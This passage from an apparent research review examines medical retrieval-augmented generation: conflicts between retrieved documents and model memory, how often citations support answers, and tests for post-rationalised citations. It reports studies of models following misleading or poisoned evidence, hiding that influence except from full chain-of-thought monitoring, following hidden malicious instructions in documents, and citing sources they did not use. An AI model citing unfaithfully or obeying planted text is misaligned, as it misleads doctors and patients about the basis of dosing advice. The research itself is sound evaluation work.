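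Most of the shortfall seems to have a cause other than the model's memory. Zeng and colleagues studied the small Qwen3-4B most closely. Only 5.9% of its responses kept outdated content, while 41.5% failed to incorporate the revision fully. Common faults included leaving out a condition or getting the strength of a recommendation wrong. Even the outdated content may not have come from training, because the old recommendation was also in the input. Instructing the model to prioritize the new evidence cut outdated content to 4.3% but had no clear effect on full incorporation.

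Retrieved documents can also contradict one another. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on patients' questions about medicines, which they answered from research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent. A search engine that ranks passages by similarity to the question can place an outdated passage above a current one.

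### Follow, override or report

Suppose the hospital protocol has the misprint and the model learned the correct rule in training. A model that always follows its documents recommends 5 mg, which is twice the correct dose, but the doctor can trace the error to the protocol, and the hospital can correct the protocol for everyone. A model that overrides the protocol recommends the correct 2.5 mg, but the doctor has no document that supports that dose. If the model cites the protocol anyway, the citation is incorrect.

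Which policy gives better answers depends on how reliable the documents are compared with the model's memory. Let *d* be the probability that the passage is right and *m* the probability that the memory is right, and assume that their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the passage is:

*d*(1 − *m*) / (*d*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *d*))

To use invented percentages, if a well-kept collection is right 99% of the time and the model's memory 90%, the passage is right in 11 of 12 such conflicts, and the model should normally follow it. If a neglected collection is right only 80% of the time, the passage is right in fewer than a third of them. The formula treats all errors as equally likely and equally harmful, but a passage that recommends a lethal dose deserves much less trust than the average passage in the same collection. A model should therefore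 follow ordinary guidance and reject extreme recommendations, but the models in MedCounterFact mostly failed to reject even those.

A third policy is to report the conflict. For the 83-year-old, the model could write that the hospital protocol sets the limit at 50 kg, which means a dose of 5 mg. It could add that it recalls a limit of 60 kg on the US label, which would mean 2.5 mg, and that the doctor should check. The doctor can then see the rule behind each dose, and someone may fix the protocol. This seems clearly the best reply for a doctor who has the label to hand. A patient may be less able to work out which limit is right.

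Models do not readily give such warnings. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added misleading statements to medical questions, and average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. A follow-up with three reasoning models, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026), compared made-up evidence with bare assertions of an answer. The models were least likely to disclose the kind of misleading text that influenced them most. Monitoring detected this influence reliably only with the full chain of thought, which the leading companies withhold.

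Prompts that alert the model to the conflict have not worked well either. Mo and colleagues tried adding a warning from a second model that had checked the evidence for absurd or dangerous claims. They also tried showing the model the answer it had given without the trials. Each method made two small models slightly more cautious, but they still tended to accept the evidence.

Software outside the model could help detect and report conflicts. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that produces separate answers from parametric memory, a local collection and a fresh search, then resolves disagreements between them. If such a system showed disagreements to the doctor instead of resolving them, the doctor wouldn't have to rely on the model to flag them. *ARCagent* (2026) handles conflicts between guidelines on chronic fatigue syndrome by keeping a register of which sources disagree and on which claims.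 That should be more dependable than relying on the model to detect conflicts, but somebody has to maintain the register, and it doesn't cover conflicts with the model's memory.

Doctors would also probably start to ignore warnings if they had to check a dozen to find one real error. With the well-kept collection above, memory and passage would conflict in about 11% of answers, and in 11 out of 12 of those the protocol would be right and the model's memory wrong. A developer could show a warning only when the model is confident of its memory or when the difference could seriously harm the patient, as doubling the dose of an anticoagulant could. No warning would appear if the model had learned the same mistake that the protocol contains.

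## Whether the retrieved sources support the answer

A doctor who gets an answer with sources can open them and check whether they support it. Researchers do the same check on thousands of answers. They split each answer into separate claims, compare each claim with the retrieved passages, and report the share of claims that the passages support. Many of them call this share "faithfulness".

Suppose a system retrieves two passages of the apixaban label for the 83-year-old woman who weighs 57 kg. Passage A has the dosing rule for atrial fibrillation, and passage B has the dose after a hip or knee replacement. The model's answer makes five claims, all of them true:

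| Claim | Passage cited | Does A or B support it? | Does the cited passage support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients with atrial fibrillation take 5 mg twice a day | A | Yes | Yes |
| Patients who meet two of three criteria take 2.5 mg | A | Yes | Yes |
| She meets two of them, age and weight | A | Yes | Yes |
| The creatinine limit is 1.5 mg/dL | B | Yes | No |
| Ketoconazole raises the level of apixaban in the blood | None | No | No citation |

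Checking the third claim also takes the doctor's question, because the label doesn't mention this patient. The two scores are:

groundedness = claims that the retrieved text supports ÷ all claims = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

citation correctness = claims that their cited passage supports ÷ claims with a citation = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

Citation correctness drops to 60% if a missing citation counts as a failure. Some studies count only answers in which every claim has support, and by that measure this answer would score zero. Published figures can therefore differ a good deal just because researchers counted different things.

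### How well the scorers agree

Medical experts can compare the answer with its sources, but they are slow and expensive. The alternatives are an LLM judge and an entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline. GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page, splits the tested model's response into statements, and checks each statement against each source in the response. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88.0% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority view is usually easier to match than an individual's. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 81% to 88% of the time, about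 as often as they agreed with one another.

Agreement can be much lower. For *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) at the US National Library of Medicine had three annotators with biomedical training rate, on a five-point scale, how far 100 abstracts supported or contradicted a claim. The annotators then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus. Their first ratings had matched that consensus in only 54, 57 and 69 cases. Even with the scale reduced to support, neutral and contradiction, the best annotator matched it in 78. On a larger collection of 14,274 pairs, GPT-5 and other large models matched the human labels 72 to 74% of the time.

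Some of the trouble comes from claims that the source only partly supports. One claim in that collection listed four treatments for post-traumatic stress, but the source covered only two. The human label was neutral, while Jin and colleagues' model classified it as partial agreement, which seems just as reasonable.

The choice of judge can change which model ranks first. *Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care* (Pérez, Giraldo-Forero and colleagues, 2025) used two LLM judges to score seven models on groundedness, again called "faithfulness". GPT-4o ranked Claude 3.5 first, while Claude 3.5 ranked Mistral first. A physician found GPT-3.5's answers the most accurate. The test had only ten questions, so chance may account for much of these differences.

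### How often the sources support the answer

In the published version of SourceCheckup, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 questions, which gave 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported.

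Some statements are unsupported because the response cites nothing. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 with web search gave no sources in over 20% of its responses, which made every statement in them unsupported. Overall, 69% of its statements were supported. If responses with and without sources were about equally long, the figure for those with sources would be roughly 87%. Support also varied with the type of question. Around 80% of its responses to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages were fully supported, compared with around 30% for questions based on posts from a Reddit medical forum.

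Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o and that the two models had similar rates of unsupported claims. People make such mistakes too. The researchers ran their checker on published clinical guidelines, reviewed 100 of the citations it flagged, and confirmed that many did not support the text.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, are probably the medical answers that most people see. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. An entailment classifier compared statements in the overviews with the pages cited for them and found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised.

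The classifier was too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, people found support for 67. The reported disagreements imply that the classifier passed 51 of those 67 (76.1%) and 3 of the other 33 (9.1%). These two rates allow a correction:

true share = (measured share − 9.1%) ÷ (76.1% − 9.1%) = (47.1% − 9.1%) ÷ 67.0% ≈ 56.7%

Agnoli and colleagues report the same corrected figure, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. The figure excludes uncited factual statements, which made up another 20.8% of everything in the overviews. Counting those as failures would lower the figure to about 40%. An earlier study of non-medical searches, which Agnoli and colleagues cite, found only 11% of claims unsupported, but it used simpler questions and an LLM judge instead of a classifier, so the two results are hard to compare.

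Some systems give the reader a quotation as well as a link. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave fourteen models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Software checked whether each quotation was in the source, and an LLM judge then decided whether it supported the whole claim. When the quotation supported only part of the claim, the judge searched the sections given to the model for the missing evidence. The table shows the share of all claims that passed, for six of the models.

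| | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Supported after the search for more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately but tended to quote too little. In one answer it recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation covered only the aspirin and the dose, so a doctor would have to look up the 12 weeks. Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the text Claude had read, so the 37.1% mainly reflects how it chose quotations. Claude also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences are harder to support in full, but Claude scored lower at every sentence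 length.

The judge agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims (0.86 and 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The conditions were favourable because Zhang and colleagues had the questions written from the same guidelines. Most models improved when told to quote evidence for every point of a claim, but this did not close the gap.

### Real references, inaccurate summaries

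*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three things a reader needs to know about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. A reference list often shows only whether the sources exist.

In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in reply to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. This is a clear improvement on the older models in which Kim and colleagues found invented references. But Lotan and colleagues did not assess whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims.

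Other work suggests that the retrieved sources sometimes don't support the answer. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven studies, also found no fabricated citations but lists errors of interpretation despite accurate citations among the tool's limitations. According to a librarians' notice, WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence about drug therapy and found inaccuracies in both its answers and its summaries of its sources. The notice doesn't give the frequency of these inaccuracies. The miscarriage answer mentioned earlier misused a real source by summarising research that did not apply.

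Any such audit also goes out of date quickly. *OpenEvidence*, a review of the tool, put the same question to it twice, a month apart, and the later response had ten new references.

### Where the evidence gets lost

These studies measure how often support is missing, but most don't show whether the search or the model caused the problem. Kim and colleagues examined each stage separately. They took 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam, and broke expert answers into 1,924 facts that an adequate answer must contain. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows then made 80,482 judgements about the passages, the citations and 800 answers from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without RAG.

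The search was the biggest problem. Most of the sixteen passages it returned for each question were irrelevant, and all sixteen together contained only 40.7% of the must-have facts. The models then selected poorly from these passages. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages cited by GPT-4o and 43.0% of those cited by Llama were relevant, and GPT-4o left about half of the relevant passages uncited. The cited passages contained 30.6% of the must-have facts for GPT-4o and 22.1% for Llama.

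For these figures, Kim and colleagues counted a passage as relevant if it contained a must-have fact, whether or not it supported the statement the model had attached it to. A passage that supported a true but optional remark counted as irrelevant. The figures therefore don't measure whether the citations were correct, but some were plainly wrong. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose without examining its safety. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama included material about the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

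Adding documents did not make the answers more accurate. The share of answers with no factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. For GPT-4o, that is 12 more answers with errors out of 200, and the share of its individual statements that were correct fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Some of the drop could be noise, because the experts agreed only moderately about what counted as factual (0.51 on a scale similar to Zhang and colleagues').

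Kim and colleagues also compared the must-have facts by what had happened to the evidence for them. The table shows the share of these facts that appeared in the answers, counting partial coverage as half.

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o without RAG | GPT-4o with RAG | Llama without RAG | Llama with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
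| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

With RAG, GPT-4o covered 56.4% of the facts that no retrieved passage supported, presumably from parametric memory. Without any documents, it covered 63.7% of the facts in the top row, which a retrieved passage did support, only three points fewer than with RAG. It could therefore have written much of the supported material without retrieval. The three-point gain may be an overestimate, because the answers determined which facts belonged in that row. With RAG, Llama left out facts it had given without documents, most often when no retrieved passage supported them.

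Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both stages. In the improved pipeline, the model first answers without documents, and the system uses that draft as its search query. A filter trained on the experts' judgements removes irrelevant passages before the model writes its final answer. They tested the improved pipeline on 2,374 benchmark questions and 1,278 published clinical cases. On the benchmark questions, it beat the original pipeline with all nine models, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.6 points higher than it did without documents.

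The two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, were no more accurate with retrieved documents than without them. The original pipeline lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 points on the benchmarks and 5.0 on the clinical cases. The improved pipeline lowered it by 1.0 point on both, though the benchmark difference could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models' training already covers most of what such questions test. This wouldn't apply to a hospital's own protocols or to guidance published after a model's training. Even with the improved pipeline, experts judged 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited in a sample of the clinical cases to be irrelevant.

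### When one document holds the answers

RAG did much better in a German experiment, probably because the search was far easier. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 questions about the German guideline for mouth cancer, with and without passages from that guideline. The system searched one 156-page document instead of millions of passages, and its top five results had a recall of 92% against the reference sections.

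An LLM judge checked the answers for hallucinations, defined as claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or that contained made-up specifics. It found them in 42% of answers without the guideline and 4% with it, and all five models improved. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Most of that gain came from the three weaker models, and the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant.

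The 42% probably overstates how often these models would mislead a doctor. Seventeen of the questions asked about details such as the strength of a recommendation or the grade of its evidence, and the prompt told every model to give such grades where possible. A model without the guideline has little basis for giving them, so the prompt encouraged guessing.

Vollmer and colleagues had hoped to rely on scores from three surgeons who would not know which answers had used the guideline. Software removed the citations, but the surgeons could still identify those answers in 98.5% of cases. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to measures calculated from the system's logs, such as "citation groundedness", which rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%.

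This measure depends on whether an answer cites a part of the guideline that the search retrieved, not on whether that part supports the claim. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that a model without retrieved text always scores zero, however good its answer. The rise from zero is therefore not evidence that the models used the guideline. The fall in hallucinations is better evidence, because the content of the answers changed.

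### Support added after the fact

When a passage supports a claim, the doctor can confirm that the claim has a published basis. The passage may still be wrong or out of date, as when a hospital protocol misprints the weight limit for apixaban. In Agnoli and colleagues' data, an overview's score on physicians' criteria had no relationship to the share of its statements that had support (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Doctors may still treat support as a sign that an answer is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians saw citations they judged supportive both when they corrected errors and when they abandoned right answers.

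A support score also cannot show where a claim came from, because the scorer compares only the finished answer with the passages. One model might read the 2.5 mg rule in the label while another recalls it from training. If both write the same words and cite the same passage, even a perfect scorer has to give them the same score.

Zhang and colleagues' judge searched for missing evidence for claims that Claude Opus 5 had already written. This raised the share of claims counted as supported from 37.1% to 85.1%, without changing how Claude had produced any of them. Kim and colleagues' improved pipeline also makes it harder to tell where an answer came from, because it searches with the model's own draft and so tends to find passages that agree with it. In one case the draft wrongly favoured parvovirus, so the pipeline searched for parvovirus and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis,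 ehrlichiosis.

Agnoli and colleagues consider it possible that Gemini writes the answers in Google's overviews first and then finds citations to match. They could not determine this from their data. They suggest comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieved sources, which would at least show whether the sources change the answer.

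## Whether the cited source produced the answer

Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage influenced the statement.

The system's logs show whether the first condition is met. A model that cites from what it learned in training, rather than from retrieved text, always fails it, even when the reference is real. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to support every clinical claim with an identifier from PubMed, the main database of medical papers. It gave 577 different identifiers, but 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields and only 15.3% were clinically relevant. A reader can check the second condition by opening the cited passage, but can't tell from the text whether the third is met.

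Suppose a model recalls the apixaban dose from training, then cites section 2.1 of the retrieved label because the wording matches. The citation is correct but unfaithful, which is called post-rationalisation. It does no harm to the 83-year-old woman today. But if the FDA lowered the weight limit to 50 kg and the hospital loaded the new label, the model might still recommend 2.5 mg for a woman of 57 kg while citing a label that now implies 5 mg.

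Wallat and colleagues think a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. They also draw two testable predictions from their definition. Altering the relevant fact in the cited passage should make the model change its statement or use other evidence, while adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change the citation.

### Planting the answer's words in another passage

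Wallat and colleagues tested the second prediction. For apixaban, their planting test would run as follows:

1. The model answers from five passages and cites the dosing section for "2.5 mg twice daily".
2. The tester copies that phrase to the end of a passage about storing the tablets, and leaves the dosing section in place.
3. The model answers again, and the tester checks whether it now cites the storage passage for the dose.

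The storage passage still contains no rule and does not mention patients, so a model that cites only the passages it used should not cite it.

The researchers ran the test on Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained specifically for RAG, using general questions that Wikipedia can answer. The phrases they copied were very short, such as "Emperor penguin". When they planted the phrase in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The share was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These figures exclude the roughly one-third of new answers that no longer contained the phrase.

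People usually quote the 57% figure, but it comes from the documents most likely to be cited. Some of these may have already supported the statement before any text was added to them, in which case citing them was correct.

### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with about 500 questions from each of four collections. In one case the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its input.

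Their main addition was a control. A model might cite an edited passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which it cites the passage without them:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with planted words − share citing it without them

The control, in which no words are planted, matters most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. When the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited these passages in 79 to 90% of cases after planting. The control rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer cited. Planting did not raise the citation rate, so the high share is not evidence of post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the copied claim, the control rate was almost zero and the rate attributable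 to planting was between 10.6% and 19.7%.

For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero. The model always picked the most probable next token, so removing the planted words reproduces the first answer exactly, and that answer did not cite the passage. For passages taken from another question, the researchers measured a control rate of only 0.2%.

This table gives the attributable rates for relevant but uncited passages. The last three columns are for search agents, which are models others trained from Qwen2.5-7B to look things up and answer questions.

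| Question collection | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The original model's rates range from 2.9% to 14.8%, far below 57%. The control can't explain the gap, since it subtracts nothing here. One likely reason is that Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the original one. Command R+ could attach several citations to the same phrase, so it could cite the planted document without dropping the correct one.

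Training rewarded all three agents for correct final answers. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none of the agents was rewarded for citing the passage it had used. No agent improved on the original model by an amount distinguishable from chance, and the study would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points. On RAGTruth, R-Search was slightly worse than the original model, by 3.0 points. Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search, so the result may not hold for the way people use such agents.

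Other work suggests that rewarding answers is not enough. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) scored how well the reasoning of similar agents reflected what they had retrieved. On multi-step questions, the best agent scored only 0.586 out of 1. In medicine, *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that models trained only on outcomes made the most claims without a supporting citation.

### What a moved citation shows

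Khan and Bhuyan point out that in some of these cases, a model that cites the edited passage could simply be following instructions. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the edited passage does contain the words of the claim. The researchers did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. A fragment like "Heath Ledger plays the" is hardly good support for a claim, but a longer phrase might be.

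The test is also weaker evidence about where the answer came from than about how the citation was chosen. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Ledger answer as one the model already knew. That may be right, but the model could equally have read the name in the article about Ledger and then picked a citation by matching words. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) looks for the mechanism behind citations inside a model. In the same way, a model could read the apixaban dose in section 2.1 but cite the storage passage, giving the doctor a useless reference for a dose that did come from the label.

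A citation that stays put proves little. A model that recalled the dose from training and cites section 2.1 every time would pass.

### Changing a value in every passage

To find out where the answer came from, the tester has to change the fact itself. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) did this with counterfactual substitution. The researchers found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They took the false number as a sign that the model had used the passages, and the original number as a sign that it had used its memory. They left out questions that contained the number, and normally discarded answers that gave neither number or both.

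For apixaban, the tester would change the weight limit from 60 to 50 kg in every passage that mentions it, then ask the model for the limit. If the tester changed only the cited passage, the model could still take the 60 kg figure from another one.

The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 general-knowledge questions. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

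| Model | Claims that came from memory | Answers that objected to the altered source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 0.9% |

Within the Qwen family, the share from memory rises with size, probably because larger models remember more. The rise from the two smallest models to the largest is clear, but the differences among the three largest could be due to chance. Other factors also matter, since Llama's share is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest in size. All six models are small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for today's leading models.

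The four larger models cited a source for 89 to 100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as for claims that came from the passages. In one answer, Qwen2.5-7B correctly dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 and cited three passages, although the researchers had changed the year in the passages to 1952. In another, it followed the passages despite an obvious error and reported that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967.

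Qwen2.5-14B's answers often mentioned the conflict. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the altered year, 2029, with citations, then added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. About a quarter of its results were like this. Abbas and colleagues counted them as coming from the passages because they contain the altered value. If they were excluded, the share of the model's answers that came from memory would be 20.0%.

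### An error in the first version of the test

Abbas and colleagues' first results were about twice as high as the corrected ones because they had changed the numbers in the text of the passages but not in the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory. The mistake was discovered when people who labelled a sample of answers disagreed with the automatic labels, and 15 of their 18 disagreements had this cause. After the correction, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

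Medical documents can repeat a value in even more places, so a tester who changed the apixaban weight limit in the text could easily leave the old limit in a table or a worked example.

The corrected rate still depends on the test setup. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years from the true one, 8.2% at the standard distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Giving the model four worked examples of cited answers instead of none raised the rate from 5.4% to 12.6%. *RAG-Stress* (2026), which also edits the answer in a passage, found that whether a model adopts the edit depends on the model's instructions and on where the edited passage appears.

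Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradictory evidence. A model is right to reject a passage altered to date the iPhone to 1967, and it may still have used the original passage. Conversely, a model that follows an altered label may still rely on memory when the label is unaltered. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could therefore be lower than these percentages or much higher.

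### Detecting answers from memory

Abbas and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise claims from memory without altering the passages and asking the model again. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, so guessing would score 0.5.

Entailment classifiers, which check whether a passage supports a claim, averaged 0.53 across four classifiers and six models. Abbas and colleagues attribute this result to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary use well, where the real label supports the remembered dose, but it fits this experiment less well because the researchers had removed the true value from every passage. The citations for claims from memory were therefore wrong as well as unfaithful. For Qwen2.5-7B,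 none of the 35 passages cited for such claims contained the claimed value, whereas 96.5% of those cited for the other claims did, so a simple text search would have told them apart. The classifiers apparently failed to detect a changed number, which is worrying for anyone who uses them to check drug doses.

Another approach is to remove parts of the input and see what the model depended on. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that cause the model to write it, and set out to find the causes. Their method removes random selections of sentences from the input, typically 32 times or more, and each time calculates the probability *p* that the model would write the same statement. It then fits a simple formula:

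ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if not, and *w*₁ is that sentence's score. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure favours formulas in which most scores are zero. This is why 32 runs can be enough for an input of 98 sentences.

The scores predicted well what would happen when the researchers removed other combinations of sentences. When a document contained a hidden malicious instruction and the model followed it, the method ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

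On Abbas and colleagues' task, however, ContextCite scored 0.507 with Qwen2.5-7B. Overdetermination is probably a large part of the reason. A model that learned the apixaban rule in training retains it even when a tester removes every document from the input, so it will usually write 2.5 mg with or without the label.

The best detectors compared the model's predictions for the number itself with and without the passages. One measured how much the passages reduced the model's uncertainty about the number. If the reduction was small, the model could probably have produced the number without the passages. This detector averaged 0.79 across the six models.

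A model that knows a value may still take its answer from the passages it is given. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims. When the passages were changed to state a false value, it kept the original for only 29 of these claims and gave the false value for the other 191. The detector tends to flag all 220 as suspicious, and its score fell to 0.65 on these claims alone. This would be a constant problem in medicine, because a good model knows the standard dose of most common drugs. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector is not accurate enough to act on, though whether flagging suspect citations is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

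### Why the rates differ

| | What the tester changes | What a failure shows | Models | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | Adds the answer's words to another passage | The citation follows the wording | Command R+ | 12% (random documents), 57% (relevant but uncited) |
| Khan and Bhuyan | The same, with a control | The citation follows the wording | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1–10.8% (another question's passages), 2.9–14.8% (relevant but uncited) |
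| Abbas and colleagues | Replaces a value in every passage | The answer follows memory | Five Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2–15.7% |

The planting test and the substitution test detect different faults. A model fails only the planting test if it reads the apixaban dose in the label but cites the storage passage, and only the substitution test if it recalls the dose from memory and always cites the label. On questions from the QAMPARI collection, Qwen2.5-7B failed the planting test in 9.1% of cases and the substitution test in 2.4%, though the second figure is based on only three failures.

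Abbas and colleagues also suggest that their own mistake with titles partly explains why Wallat and colleagues' rates are higher. That seems doubtful, because the planting test doesn't replace any values, so a title can't contain one that should have been replaced. The choice of documents, the citation format and the model are more likely reasons.

### What is missing for medicine

All three studies used general-knowledge questions. No published medical study appears to have measured how often a cited passage influenced the answer. Some medical studies use "faithfulness" to mean something else. *MedAgent-R1* uses "citation faithfulness" to mean that the cited evidence supports the claim. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) has a "faithfulness rate" for answers about drugs, which accepts a citation if it comes from a suitable kind of database or shares at least two words with the reference answer,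 so a passage could pass by sharing only "apixaban" and "daily".

Other medical studies come closer to testing whether the cited source produced the answer. The ClashEval experiment altered drug doses in reference pages, and Mo and colleagues replaced treatments with poisons in the text of trials. Both found that models often follow the altered text, but neither examined the citations. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) covers software that decides whether a patient can join a clinical trial. When the software rejects someone, the researchers remove the stated reasons from the patient's chart and rerun the software. This tests the influence of facts about the patient rather than cited literature.

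*CLIR-Bench* (2026) also edits patient data. When researchers changed the decisive measurements in a patient's record so that the right answer changed, models changed their answers to match in under 1.2% of cases. Most of the models did about as well as random guessing even when the edits were irrelevant, so they may have been unable to read the data.

Kim and colleagues found that statements citing a relevant passage were more often factual than those citing an irrelevant one. Relevant passages could improve what models write, or well-known facts could be both easier to find in the literature and easier for models to reproduce from training.

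The results of testing citation faithfulness in medicine are hard to predict. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory for 13.2% of the claims whose value it had already learned and 2.9% of the others. This suggests that unfaithful citations would be more frequent for a common drug like apixaban than for a new guideline or a hospital's own protocol. But the models in Mo and colleagues' study mostly accepted even absurd evidence, so memory may matter less in medicine than expected. A tester could find out by giving models the altered doses and recording which passage each one cites.

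### Choosing the evidence before writing

Some developers add citations after the model has written its answer, because a separate search can find better support. *MedCite* (2025), a medical system, refines its citations in a second pass for this reason. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, recommend adding or checking citations after drafting for most high-stakes uses, including healthcare. This advice makes sense if the aim is to let a doctor check the answer, but a citation added after drafting can't show what the model used to write it.

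Asking a model for quotations does not by itself show that the cited source produced the answer. Zhang and colleagues told their models to write each claim first and attach the quotation afterwards. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which software blocks any token that would make the quotation differ from the document, but the quotation still comes after the claim.

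*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a system that first selects short excerpts from the source documents, then writes the answer from them, so each sentence comes with its sources. People needed almost 50% less time to check the facts, mainly because they had much less text to read.

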